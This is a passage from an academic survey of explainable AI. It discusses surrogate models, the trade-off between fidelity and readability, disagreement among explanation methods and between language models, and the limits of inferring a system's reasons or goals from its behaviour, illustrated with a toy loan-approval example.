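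*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes Horty's reason model, in which each precedent also includes the judge's reason, a set of favourable factors that the judge considered sufficient to outweigh everything on the other side. Suppose a loan officer approves A and gives "steady income" as the only reason. If A's missing guarantor counts against approval and high debt is merely the absence of a point in favour, the officer is committed to the view that steady income outweighs a missing guarantor, and must also approve the applicant who has only a steady income. The lender refuses that applicant, so "steady income" cannot have been the whole reason. Under the result model, the two decisions are consistent, because the second applicant lacks A's low debt. Black-box systems usually give outcomes without reasons, so a builder who wants to use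 the reason model has to supply the reasons.

Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, use the result model to justify a classifier's predictions. They treat the classifier's training records as precedents and present each justification as an argument between a proponent and an opponent of the prediction. Suppose the classifier predicts that the lender will approve the applicant with a steady income, high debt and a guarantor. The proponent cites A as a precedent, and the opponent objects that this applicant has more debt. The proponent replies that the guarantor compensates for the debt. The opponent may also cite the refused applicant who has only a steady income. The proponent can answer that A's approval still covers the new case, because the guarantor compensates for the debt. The argument shows the reader an assumption behind the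 prediction, that a guarantor can make up for high debt.

In this example, the assumption is true of the lender. But the proponent could equally claim, falsely, that a guarantor makes up for an unsteady income. The proponent may even claim that a difference doesn't matter without naming anything that compensates for it, so every prediction can be justified in some way if a precedent with the same outcome shares a point in its favour. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge this. Their method shows what a reader must accept to justify a prediction, not how the classifier reached it.

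### Tests on public data sets

Prakken and Ratsma measured how often a classifier's prediction had a precedent with the same outcome and no relevant differences to compensate for. They used a logistic regression to predict which customers would leave a fictional telephone company ("churn") and a random forest to predict university admissions.

| Precedents | Correct predictions with such a precedent | Incorrect predictions with such a precedent |
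|---|---|---|
| Churn, 500 customers | 75.6% | 59.3% |
| Churn, 7,032 customers | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Admissions, 500 applicants | 95.1% | 68.8% |

With all 7,032 customers in the records, a matching precedent is almost no evidence that a prediction is right. More than half of these customers also had a precedent for the opposite outcome, so one could find support for nearly any prediction.

The precedents in this test had the outcomes recorded in the data sets. In *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) used the target's past outputs instead, which brings the method closer to a surrogate. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on half of the churn data and gave it the other 3,516 customers one by one, adding each prediction to the stock of precedents. About 69 percent of cases had a precedent with no relevant difference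 when the recorded outcomes were used, and the share was slightly lower with the target's predictions.

The target's predictions were also more consistent than the recorded outcomes. Peters and colleagues had to delete about 240 of the 3,516 cases to remove every contradiction from the records, but fewer to do the same for the predictions. They suggest that the classifier wrongly predicts that exceptional customers will behave like similar ones, which makes its predictions more consistent. This result comes from one data set and one type of classifier, so other targets may be less consistent.

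Contradictions are common in labelled data. Across six data sets, the share of cases responsible for them ranged from zero for payment fraud to 21 percent for COMPAS. To handle this, Peters and colleagues score how well the other cases support each precedent. If three cases, including the precedent itself, agree with it and one disagrees, the simplest version of the score is 3/4. Preferring well-supported precedents reduced the number of contradictory citations for COMPAS from 492,176 to zero under three of their four scoring rules. But this only changes which precedents the method cites. The contradictory cases are still in the record, and a defendant might want to know about them.

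Later work tries to restrict which differences can compensate for each other. In *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge*, Peters, Bex and Prakken use expert knowledge to support claims that one difference compensates for another. In *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2026), one set of features can compensate for another only if a separate classifier gives it more than three times as much importance. With this restriction, some cases have no justified outcome, or have justified outcomes for both sides, and the method then chooses the more common outcome. Peters and colleagues use this version to make the decisions itself, so it is a readable model of the kind Rudin recommends rather than a surrogate. On some tasks it does about as well as a decision tree.

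### Vocabulary and inconsistent targets

Surrogates made of precedents have the strictest requirements for features. Each feature must favour one side, whatever the other features are. Prakken and Ratsma take these directions from correlations in the data, but they note that this can go wrong. For example, purple might be a sign of edibility only in large mushrooms. Peters and colleagues point out that blood pressure doesn't fit either, because both very high and very low values can indicate illness. A target that handles such features sensibly would appear to contradict its own precedents.

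Sufficient reasons need a complete description of the case, though they don't need directions. If the target also uses a postcode that the builder has left out, two applicants with the same listed facts can get different decisions, and no set of those facts is sufficient for either decision. Dietrich and List's approach would let the builder add any property that distinguishes the two applicants. This makes their approach the easiest to fit, but a property chosen this way may be irrelevant to the decision.

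A fully described target can still behave strangely. Suppose a fault in the lender's software makes it refuse B, while its other seven decisions stay the same. A's sufficient reason becomes steady income, low debt and no guarantor, because adding a guarantor would now lead to a refusal. This is correct, but A might conclude that lacking a guarantor is a strength. The ranking of bundles can also fit the change, by moving B's bundle below "no loan". Only the precedents conflict with the refusal, since A's approval requires B's approval under the a fortiori rule. The conflict arises because the builder supplies that rule as a standard for how a lender ought to decide, rather than learning it from the target's outputs.

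## The trade-off between matching the system and yielding reasons

Whether a surrogate consists of weights, rules or precedents, it must be small enough to read and still match the target, and these aims conflict. A copy of the lender's whole system would match every decision but be no easier to read than the original. At the other extreme, the one-word surrogate "approve" matches the decision about applicant A but gives no reason for it.

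### From a constant to a copy

The trade-off is easy to measure with decision trees, because each level adds one more question before a decision. The table shows how many of the toy lender's decisions the best tree of each depth matches.

| Levels in the tree | All eight cases | A and three neighbours | B and three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one answer for everyone) | 5 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
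| 1 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Over all eight cases, the one-level rule "approve if income is steady" gets seven decisions right. Adding a second level gets no more right, and three levels are needed to reproduce the lender's rule in full. Around A, the two-level rule "approve if income is steady and debt is low" is enough.

For an applicant with none of the three facts, the surrogate needs no questions. The lender refuses this applicant and all three nearest neighbours, so a surrogate that always outputs "refuse" has perfect fidelity over the neighbourhood. But it gives the applicant no information about what counted against them.

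A smaller region can be harder to match. A one-level tree matches the lender's decision in 88 percent of all cases but in only 75 percent of those around A. The lender approves half of the cases around A and refuses the other half, and no single question separates them.

### Fidelity, complexity and coverage

Poyiadzi and colleagues treat a surrogate as a compromise between fidelity, complexity and coverage. For example, a builder might fix the neighbourhood, allow at most five non-zero weights, and look for the highest fidelity. For any one neighbourhood, the best compromises form a Pareto frontier, along which a builder can gain fidelity only by adding complexity. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that shrinking the neighbourhood allows higher fidelity at a given complexity but reduces coverage. Between two surrogates of equal fidelity and complexity, they prefer the one with more coverage,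 because its reasons apply to more cases.

They tested this by drawing 2,000 points evenly from a ball around a case and varying the radius. In one test, the target was a neural network trained on circles of points, and the surrogates were decision trees of any size. As the ball shrank, the trees got smaller and still matched the target well. In another, on diabetes data, the surrogates were logistic models with a Lasso penalty. Smaller balls generally gave higher fidelity with fewer non-zero weights.

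These demonstrations are small, but part of the result holds in general. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that for surrogates of a given size, the smallest achievable worst-case error is never greater in a region than over all inputs. This is compatible with the result for A, because the share of cases matched can fall even when the worst error doesn't grow.

Changing the radius can also reverse a reason. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted logistic surrogates to a network that separated two crescents of points. The first feature had a positive weight in the largest ball and a negative weight in the smaller ones. When they refitted the surrogate 500 times at each radius, using 200 points each time, the average weight of one feature again changed sign.

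A loan example shows how both signs can be correct. Suppose a lender approves requests for between €5,000 and €20,000, and the requests it receives range evenly from €1,000 to €50,000. It refuses someone who asks for €4,900. Among requests within €500 of this one, larger requests are more likely to be approved, so the amount gets a positive weight. Over the whole range, the average approved request is €12,500 and the average refused request is about €31,000, so the amount gets a negative weight. An applicant who acted on the negative weight would ask for less and be refused again.

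Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore recommend looking at a range of radii instead of searching for the right one. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) want builders to report the neighbourhood, the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit, and any disagreement between local and global surrogates. They warn that high-fidelity surrogates often grow until they are hard to read, and suggest adding a readable summary, such as a short set of rules. But this summary is a smaller surrogate, so the builder faces the same trade-off.

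### The argument that readable reasons cost faithfulness

So far the conflict has been about outputs. A stronger claim is that readability also costs faithfulness, so that the reasons people can read are partly not the target's. The argument has four steps:

1. People can read reasons only from a small model.
2. The target is not that small, even in the neighbourhood of the case.
3. So a readable surrogate gives some wrong outputs in the neighbourhood.
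4. Where its outputs are wrong, its reasons are not the target's.

Each step is open to objections.

### Whether a readable model has to be small

Rudin supports small models by citing the finding that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. But she adds that sparsity helps in some fields and not in others. The pneumonia model that Weld describes adds up many separate contributions, and a doctor can inspect the one for asthma without keeping the rest in mind.

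A long model might also be readable because it is regular. Suzuki and Wang (2026) reply in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that a regular model always has a short equivalent. For example, a million repetitions of "01" are long but easy to understand, and a one-line program can produce them. This reply doesn't apply to the pneumonia model, whose terms need not follow any pattern.

A better vocabulary can also shorten a model. If a tree can test whether an applicant "has some security", meaning low debt or a guarantor, it needs only two levels to match all eight of the lender's decisions. This makes the model simpler for loan officers who already think in terms of security. Otherwise, someone has to define the term for them, which adds back the question that the tree left out.

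Neural networks can learn such vocabularies from data. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable network for tabular data that was more accurate than other interpretable models on nearly all the data sets tested, and equal to every black-box baseline on two. This is good evidence that learned features can shorten a model without much loss of accuracy, but not that an applicant would understand the features.

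### Which targets small trees can approximate

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, show how much depends on vocabulary. They fix the questions that a tree may ask and measure its complexity by its depth. If the set of questions isn't too flexible (in technical terms, if it has finite VC dimension), exactly one of the following holds for any yes/no target:

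- The target is not approximable. For some distribution of cases, trees cannot get below a certain error, however large they are.
- The target is approximable but not interpretable. Trees can reach any accuracy on any distribution, but no formula relating depth to accuracy works for all distributions.
- The target is uniformly interpretable. A single depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution.

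Their example is a target that outputs "yes" inside a circle and "no" outside. A tree that can split only on horizontal position cannot approximate the circle. A tree that can split along any straight line can approximate it as closely as desired, but it needs more and more lines as the cases cluster closer to the edge. If there is a gap around the edge with no cases in it, a polygon fits inside the gap, and a fixed number of lines is enough. If the tree could split on distance from the centre, it would need only one split.

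There is no intermediate case, such as a target whose trees must grow slowly but without limit as the required accuracy rises. The proof starts with trees that are only slightly better than guessing, such as trees that are right 51 percent of the time. Suppose some fixed depth achieves this on every distribution. A theorem from game theory guarantees a random mixture of such trees that is right about 51 percent of the time on each individual case. The majority vote of enough trees drawn from this mixture is right on every case in a finite sample, and sampling theory extends this to the whole distribution with as small an error as desired. These trees can be chained into one whose depth doesn't depend on the desired accuracy. If no fixed depth achieves 51 percent on every distribution, then every depth fails on some distribution. For any proposed formula that sets depth by accuracy, some mixture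 of these distributions requires deeper trees than the formula allows.

A neighbourhood is a distribution of cases, so a uniformly interpretable target has a local surrogate of limited depth around every case. But that surrogate may be far too deep to read. With 291 yes/no features, a tree with 291 levels can match any target, so every such target counts as "uniformly interpretable". Bressan and colleagues prove that the trees exist but leave open how to find them.

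### Whether the target is simple near the case

A target that takes a large tree to match everywhere may still be simple near one applicant. Rao considers targets whose output changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance. Within a distance of δ/*L* from the applicant, the output stays within δ of the applicant's own output, so a constant surrogate set to that value is accurate to within δ. This surrogate is guaranteed to be faithful in that region, but it gives no reasons because it does not depend on any of the applicant's features.

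Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, doubt that a local explanation of an unrestricted target helps predict its other decisions. They start with all the targets the recipient considers possible. They call an explanation informative if it rules out combinations of decisions on other cases that were still possible after the recipient learned the target's decision.

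Suppose applicant A learns from an exact surrogate what the lender would decide for A's three neighbours. If A knows nothing else about the lender, the other four applicants could still get any of 16 combinations of decisions. If A also knows that improving a fact never turns an approval into a refusal, A's own approval leaves six combinations for those four applicants, and the surrogate reduces them to five by ruling out a lender that approves everyone. This modest gain depends on the background knowledge.

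Günther and colleagues prove similar results for common methods. SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about shallow ones. Gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature, are informative if the target's slopes and curvature are small, but not if the target may be any differentiable function. The builder therefore needs evidence that the target is simple, which a good fit around one case doesn't provide.

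Engineers can also train a simpler target. Image networks usually contain ReLUs, units whose response has a sharp corner, and such networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) rounded off the corner and retrained the networks. Maps of each pixel's influence became less grainy, so an explanation method had less detail to smooth away. This makes the trade-off less severe, but only for someone who can retrain the target.

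### Lower bounds from description length

Two recent results seem to show that readable surrogates must make errors. Both measure a task's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program for it (Kolmogorov complexity).

Rao proves that if a surrogate's shortest program is shorter than the target's by more than a small constant, the surrogate and target differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the surrogate's program would also compute the target, which would then have a program shorter than its shortest one.

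The proof is sound, but it guarantees only one error and doesn't place it in any particular neighbourhood. That error might concern an applicant unlike anyone who has ever applied. A huge network may also compute something that a short program could compute. For example, if a network with 330 million weights gave the toy lender's eight decisions, one sentence would still describe them all.

Suzuki and Wang prove a bound for explanations of single inputs. They call an explanation completely faithful if a program can calculate from it the exact probability of every possible output. This is a condition on outputs, so it amounts to perfect fidelity. For an input *x* and a correct output *y*, leaving out small terms, they show that

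surprise at *y* + length of the explanation ≥ length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*

The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to *y*, so it is low for a good system. If a short explanation determined all the probabilities and *y* was likely, a few extra symbols would be enough to pick out *y*. The explanation and those symbols would together form a short program for *y*. If no such program exists, either the explanation is long or the system performs badly.

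This is persuasive for a chatbot that writes long, intricate answers but not for a lender, because a program that prints "refuse" is very short for any applicant. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete, but that doesn't follow for yes/no decisions. They also leave open how short an explanation could be if it only had to be nearly exact.

### No surrogate is best in every neighbourhood

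Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, fit a simple model to the target in some neighbourhood. The methods differ only in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple family can achieve over all inputs. A surrogate from this family may be accurate in its own neighbourhood, but there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least *d*. This is because every model in the family has an error of at least *d* on some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood containing that input.

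For linear surrogates of the toy lender, *d* is 1/3 if we measure error as the absolute difference. The best linear model has weights of 2/3 for steady income and 1/3 each for low debt and a guarantor, with an intercept of −1/3. The surrogate that is exact on A's neighbourhood does much worse outside it, giving −1 for the applicant with none of the three facts, an error of 1.

The theorem is trivial when the target belongs to the simple family, because *d* is then zero. The second neighbourhood may also lie far from the case, so the theorem doesn't show that a surrogate errs where the builder meant it to hold. It does show that asking for the best explanation makes no sense until someone specifies a neighbourhood.

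### Whether an error spoils a reason

A surrogate that gives a wrong output somewhere in the neighbourhood may still give the right reasons for the case. Koriche and colleagues distinguish error over the whole neighbourhood from error on inputs that share the facts the explanation relies on. An explanation can be accurate on those inputs and inaccurate on the rest.

The rule "approve if income is steady and debt is low", for example, wrongly refuses an applicant with a steady income, high debt and a guarantor. Because this applicant's debt is high, the mistake doesn't affect the claim that a steady income and low debt are sufficient for A's approval. Errors in cases closer to A's are more worrying, and Burger found a surrogate's largest errors there. Even those might be acceptable idealisations, like the simplifications in a scientific model.

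Matching a system's outputs doesn't guarantee correct reasons either. Rudin describes a system that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a fairly accurate surrogate could contain the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the system never uses race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

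The argument that readability reduces faithfulness therefore does not hold in general. It may still hold in a particular case, but to show this the builder has to find out on which inputs the surrogate errs and whether the displayed reasons depend on them.

### Letting the simple model decide

Rudin argues that any explanation worth having alongside the original system must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would make the system unnecessary. She adds that if a surrogate agrees with the system 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. People who can't tell which ones are wrong can't trust the explanations or the system.

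The first part of this argument works against global surrogates that claim to reproduce the whole target, but not against explanations that describe only part of it. A's sufficient reason is exactly right about the lender but incomplete. The lender still needs its system because the reason doesn't determine what happens to an applicant with high debt. As for the 90 percent, a builder can check with a single query whether the surrogate matches the target on the applicant's own case, but checking the reasons is harder.

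She proposes letting a readable model make the decision. Its reasons are then the reasons the system actually uses, and engineers have one model to debug instead of two. Using few inputs also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If a typist got each of COMPAS's 130 or so factors wrong 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of forms would contain at least one error. With two factors, the figure would be about 2 percent.

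The main dispute is about accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms performed within 1 percent of each other on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms did. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts that Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring models at Fair, Isaac, similarly tried many ways of making them more complex and saw no gain.

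Other evidence is more mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were slightly more accurate than readable models. It also describes a study of policy problems that found no direct trade-off, but the supposedly interpretable models in that study were not inherently easier to explain.

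A small loss of accuracy may be acceptable if it makes parole decisions readable, but a bank with 100 million customers may not accept the same loss. Readable models can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that those designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

Someone who wants a readable model to make decisions also has to choose what to train it on. Craven and Shavlik's trees were more accurate when trained to imitate a network than when trained directly on the data, so training on an opaque model's predictions can help. But *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports several cases in which linear surrogates closely matched a network's predictions yet predicted real outcomes less well than linear models trained on the data. High fidelity is therefore a poor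 reason to use a surrogate to make decisions without testing it on real outcomes.

Applicants and outside auditors can't act on Rudin's proposal, because they don't choose the lender's system. The companies that do may have little incentive to change it. Rudin points out that a firm selling individual predictions could lose its profits if customers could use a simple published formula instead, and she sees policy as the only way around this. Until a lender replaces its system, applicants who want to know why they were refused still have to rely on some explanation of that system.

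## How different reasons can produce the same recommendations

Applicant B's case showed that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still leave out some of the target's reasons. B's surrogate, "approve whenever income is steady", differs from the lender's rule only for the applicant who has a steady income and nothing else. That applicant is two changes away from B, so testing B's nearest neighbours cannot reveal the difference.

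As with applicant A, the neighbourhood around B leaves four of the lender's eight decisions open, so 16 rules match the lender's decisions there. Most are odd. For example, one refuses applicants who have low debt and a guarantor but no steady income, yet approves applicants with none of the three. If the builder can assume that improving a fact never turns an approval into a refusal, only the lender's actual rule and "approve whenever income is steady" remain. Far more rules fit in larger systems, because with ten yes/no facts, a case and its ten nearest neighbours make up only 11 of the 1,024 possible cases.

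Even with all eight decisions, the builder could not tell whether the lender's program first checks debt or first looks for a guarantor. The builder may therefore be wrong about the reasons because some outputs are missing, or because different processes produce the same outputs.

### Formulas that imitate clinicians

Psychologists ran into both problems when they fitted formulas to human judgments. In *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, Dhami and Mumpower (2018) trace this work, later called "policy capturing", to Hammond's studies of how clinicians use the information they have.

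Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, described a clinician's judgment as a weighted sum of the available facts, much as LIME describes a classifier's output. Hoffman warned that even if such a formula predicted perfectly, "one cannot conclude that the mental process has been 'discovered'". Suppose a judge's ratings always equal *X* + *Y*, where *X* and *Y* are two test scores. They also equal √(*X*² + *Y*² + 2*XY*), as long as *X* + *Y* isn't negative. No one can tell from the ratings alone whether the judge adds the scores or follows a more complicated procedure.

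The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures, which a mineralogist can distinguish with optical tests. Hoffman thought that a formula for someone's judgments was like the chemical formula, correct but incomplete.

Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then rated the same people again several days later. A weighted sum of this information correlated at 0.948 with Judge 15's ratings, although Judge 15's two sets of ratings correlated with each other at only 0.876. For Judge 18, the weighted sum correlated at 0.829. When Hoffman then asked both judges to divide 100 points among the nine pieces of information by importance, Judge 18's points were close to the formula's weights, but Judge 15's differed noticeably on three of the nine. The better-fitting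 formula therefore matched its judge's own account less closely. Judge 15 may have had poor insight into their own judgments, or the formula may have had the wrong weights, and we can't tell which from the fit.

A regression can also give weight to information that the judge never used. In one of Hoffman's examples, two pieces of information correlate with each other at 0.707. The judgments correlate at 0.4 with the first and not at all with the second. The regression gives the second a weight of −0.566, and Hoffman notes that this would happen even if the judge had never seen that information. Hoffman corrected for this by multiplying each weight by that item's correlation with the judgments, which reduces the second item's weight to zero.

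A clinician's description of their own reasoning doesn't establish how they reached their judgments either. One psychologist told researchers that certain personality scores mattered in pairs, and mostly when they were extreme. Hoffman built a formula from this description, and its results correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. The correlation for a plain weighted sum was slightly higher, at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. That could be true, but by Hoffman's own argument, the weighted sum's good fit doesn't show that the psychologist was adding up scores.

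### When the formula beats the clinician

A formula fitted to a person's judgments can predict the facts better than that person does. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had each tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones, rating 861 patients from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each psychologist's ratings, without using the actual diagnoses, and then compared both the ratings and the formulas' predictions with those diagnoses.

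| Source of the predictions | Correlation with actual diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Best weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The formula did better than the clinician it modeled in 86 percent of cases. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better 72 percent of the time.

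Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. The results for the 29 clinicians' average ratings support this. Averaging removes most of the random error, and fitting a formula to the average brought no further gain.

The formulas did better than the clinicians even though they missed part of the clinicians' judgment, correlating with their ratings at only about 0.77 on average. The part of the ratings that the formulas missed correlated slightly, at about 0.08, with the part of the diagnoses that a weighted sum could not predict, so the clinicians had apparently noticed something real that their formulas left out. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later reanalysis of the data set Goldberg used, found that formulas that accounted for the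 scatter among a patient's scores fitted the clinicians' ratings better than linear formulas did.

A formula can also predict well without the right weights. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes a formula for predicting how well a university's faculty would later rate its students. It gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college. Its predictions correlated at 0.48 with the later ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments. The equal weights also predicted better than weights estimated from half of the students. A surrogate's success at predicting real outcomes is therefore poor evidence that its weights match the target's.

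### Language models that agree on answers

*Surrogate Fidelity*, published by researchers at Meta in June 2026, measured the same gap between eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Its surrogates are other language models rather than simple models fitted to the target's outputs, so the results don't directly measure how well a method like LIME works. They do show how much one can learn about a system's reasons from another system that gives similar answers.

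The main test used 3,270 yes/no questions, each with a passage containing the evidence:

1. The researchers recorded each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no".
2. They removed one sentence from the prompt and recorded the log-odds again. If the probability of "yes" fell from 0.9 to 0.6, for instance, the log-odds fell from 2.20 to 0.41, so the sentence had an effect of 1.79.
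3. They put the sentence back and repeated this for every other sentence, which gave 27,516 effects per model.
4. For each pair of models, they calculated the squared correlation (r²) between the two sets of answers, and then between the two sets of sentence effects.

The median r² was 0.718 for answers and 0.451 for sentence effects. Shuffling the effects gave an r² of 0.175. Repeating the measurements on the same model gave at least 0.913, so measurement noise explains little of the disagreement. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, the median for effects fell to 0.168.

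The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is harder to interpret than it looks, because much of the agreement on answers comes from both models answering "yes" to some questions and "no" to others. The researchers therefore separated the questions by correct answer.

| Questions | Median r², answers | Median r², sentence effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
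| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models are right and the correct answer is the same for every question, only their confidence can vary, and they agree less about that than about which sentences matter. This comparison is also biased, because choosing questions that both models get right restricts the range of their log-odds. The results therefore don't show that models always share answers more than evidence. But even in the best row, one model's sentence effects account for only 56 percent of the variation in another's.

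Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o, but its reliability varied widely between questions. For the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the passage sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o 82 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent by chance and 63 percent by simple word overlap. For the remaining questions, it was right only 47 percent of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help to predict when it would identify the right sentence.

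The study covers only questions with a few fixed answers. It also leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose providers don't reveal the necessary probabilities, so it does not show whether newer models agree more closely.

Smaller models show a similar pattern. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on each of 24 data sets, then compared the models' SHAP values in cases where all five gave the same label. The rank correlation between two models' lists of features was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. When both types of model labelled a defendant high-risk, the tree model's main factor was typically prior convictions and the logistic regression's was age.

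We shouldn't read too much into this result, because the models agreed on the label for each case but not necessarily on its probability or on similar cases. SHAP values depend on a model's outputs for many other inputs, so two models that treat those inputs differently can get different values for the same defendant. If two models gave the same output for every possible input, their SHAP values would be identical, even if one checked debt first and the other checked for a guarantor.

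### Explanation methods that disagree

Explanations of a single prediction from a single model can also conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they often encountered such conflicts. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal. A bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

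The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign. They mostly ignored differences in the numbers, because LIME's weights and Shapley values are on different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures of agreement and applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods, using two tabular data sets as well as one of news articles and one of photographs.

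For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both worked with patches of pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that worked with single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

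Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. An owner free to choose among several well-fitting surrogates can pick the one with the most flattering reasons.

Newer studies have found similar problems. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) extended the measurements to models that summarise text, and explored whether explaining a text in segments would reduce the disagreement. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the methods the same but replaced exact ages in the data with one representative value per age band. Between 0.8 and 5.8 percent of predictions changed class and accuracy stayed about the same, but most cases got a materially different SHAP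 attribution.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods measure different things. Applicant B's low debt, for example, had a weight of 0 in the nearest-neighbour surrogate but a Shapley value of 0.083, and both numbers are right. The data scientist's two explanations of a bankruptcy may also both have been right, but an applicant would need to know what each one measured.

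In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad (2026) identify a more precise cause. They prove that methods disagree because groups of features interact, meaning that the effect of one group depends on another. If the builder chooses groups that don't interact, the methods all give the same explanation. This is an advance for systems whose features can be divided into such groups. In the toy lender's rule, though, steady income interacts with both low debt and the guarantor, so the only grouping that removes every interaction puts all three facts together. The methods would then agree on something A and B already knew, that the whole application explained the decision.

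### Goals that behaviour does not reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that when several accounts fit an agent's behaviour, we can't identify its goals by choosing the simplest. They divide an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

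Here are four accounts of the toy lender, all of which fit its eight decisions:

- It wants its loans repaid, and it approves the applicants who are likely to repay.
- It wants its loans to go unpaid, and it always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- It wants nothing, and it follows a fixed rule.
- It wants only to make exactly the decisions that it makes, and it succeeds.

Any goal fits the observed behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the goal and produces that behaviour.

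Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest program for it. A program for any correct account can also compute the agent's behaviour. A few more lines of code can then construct the third or fourth account from that behaviour, so no correct account can be much simpler than those two. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes very little code, so an account in which the agent wants defaults is about as simple as one in which it wants repayment. These steps assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which a favoured account has a very short program.

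Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account people would find reasonable is more complex than the empty ones. Their evidence is that a reasonable account of a person has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is, and that people disagree about which choices are rational. Even if this conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

The result carries over to some claims about reasons but not others. A builder could reverse every weight in a linear surrogate and read low scores as approvals, and the recommendations would stay the same. This causes no confusion in practice because builders agree that a positive weight counts towards approval. Given that convention, the lender's eight decisions fully determine how low debt affects the output, so claims about explanatory reasons of this kind are safe.

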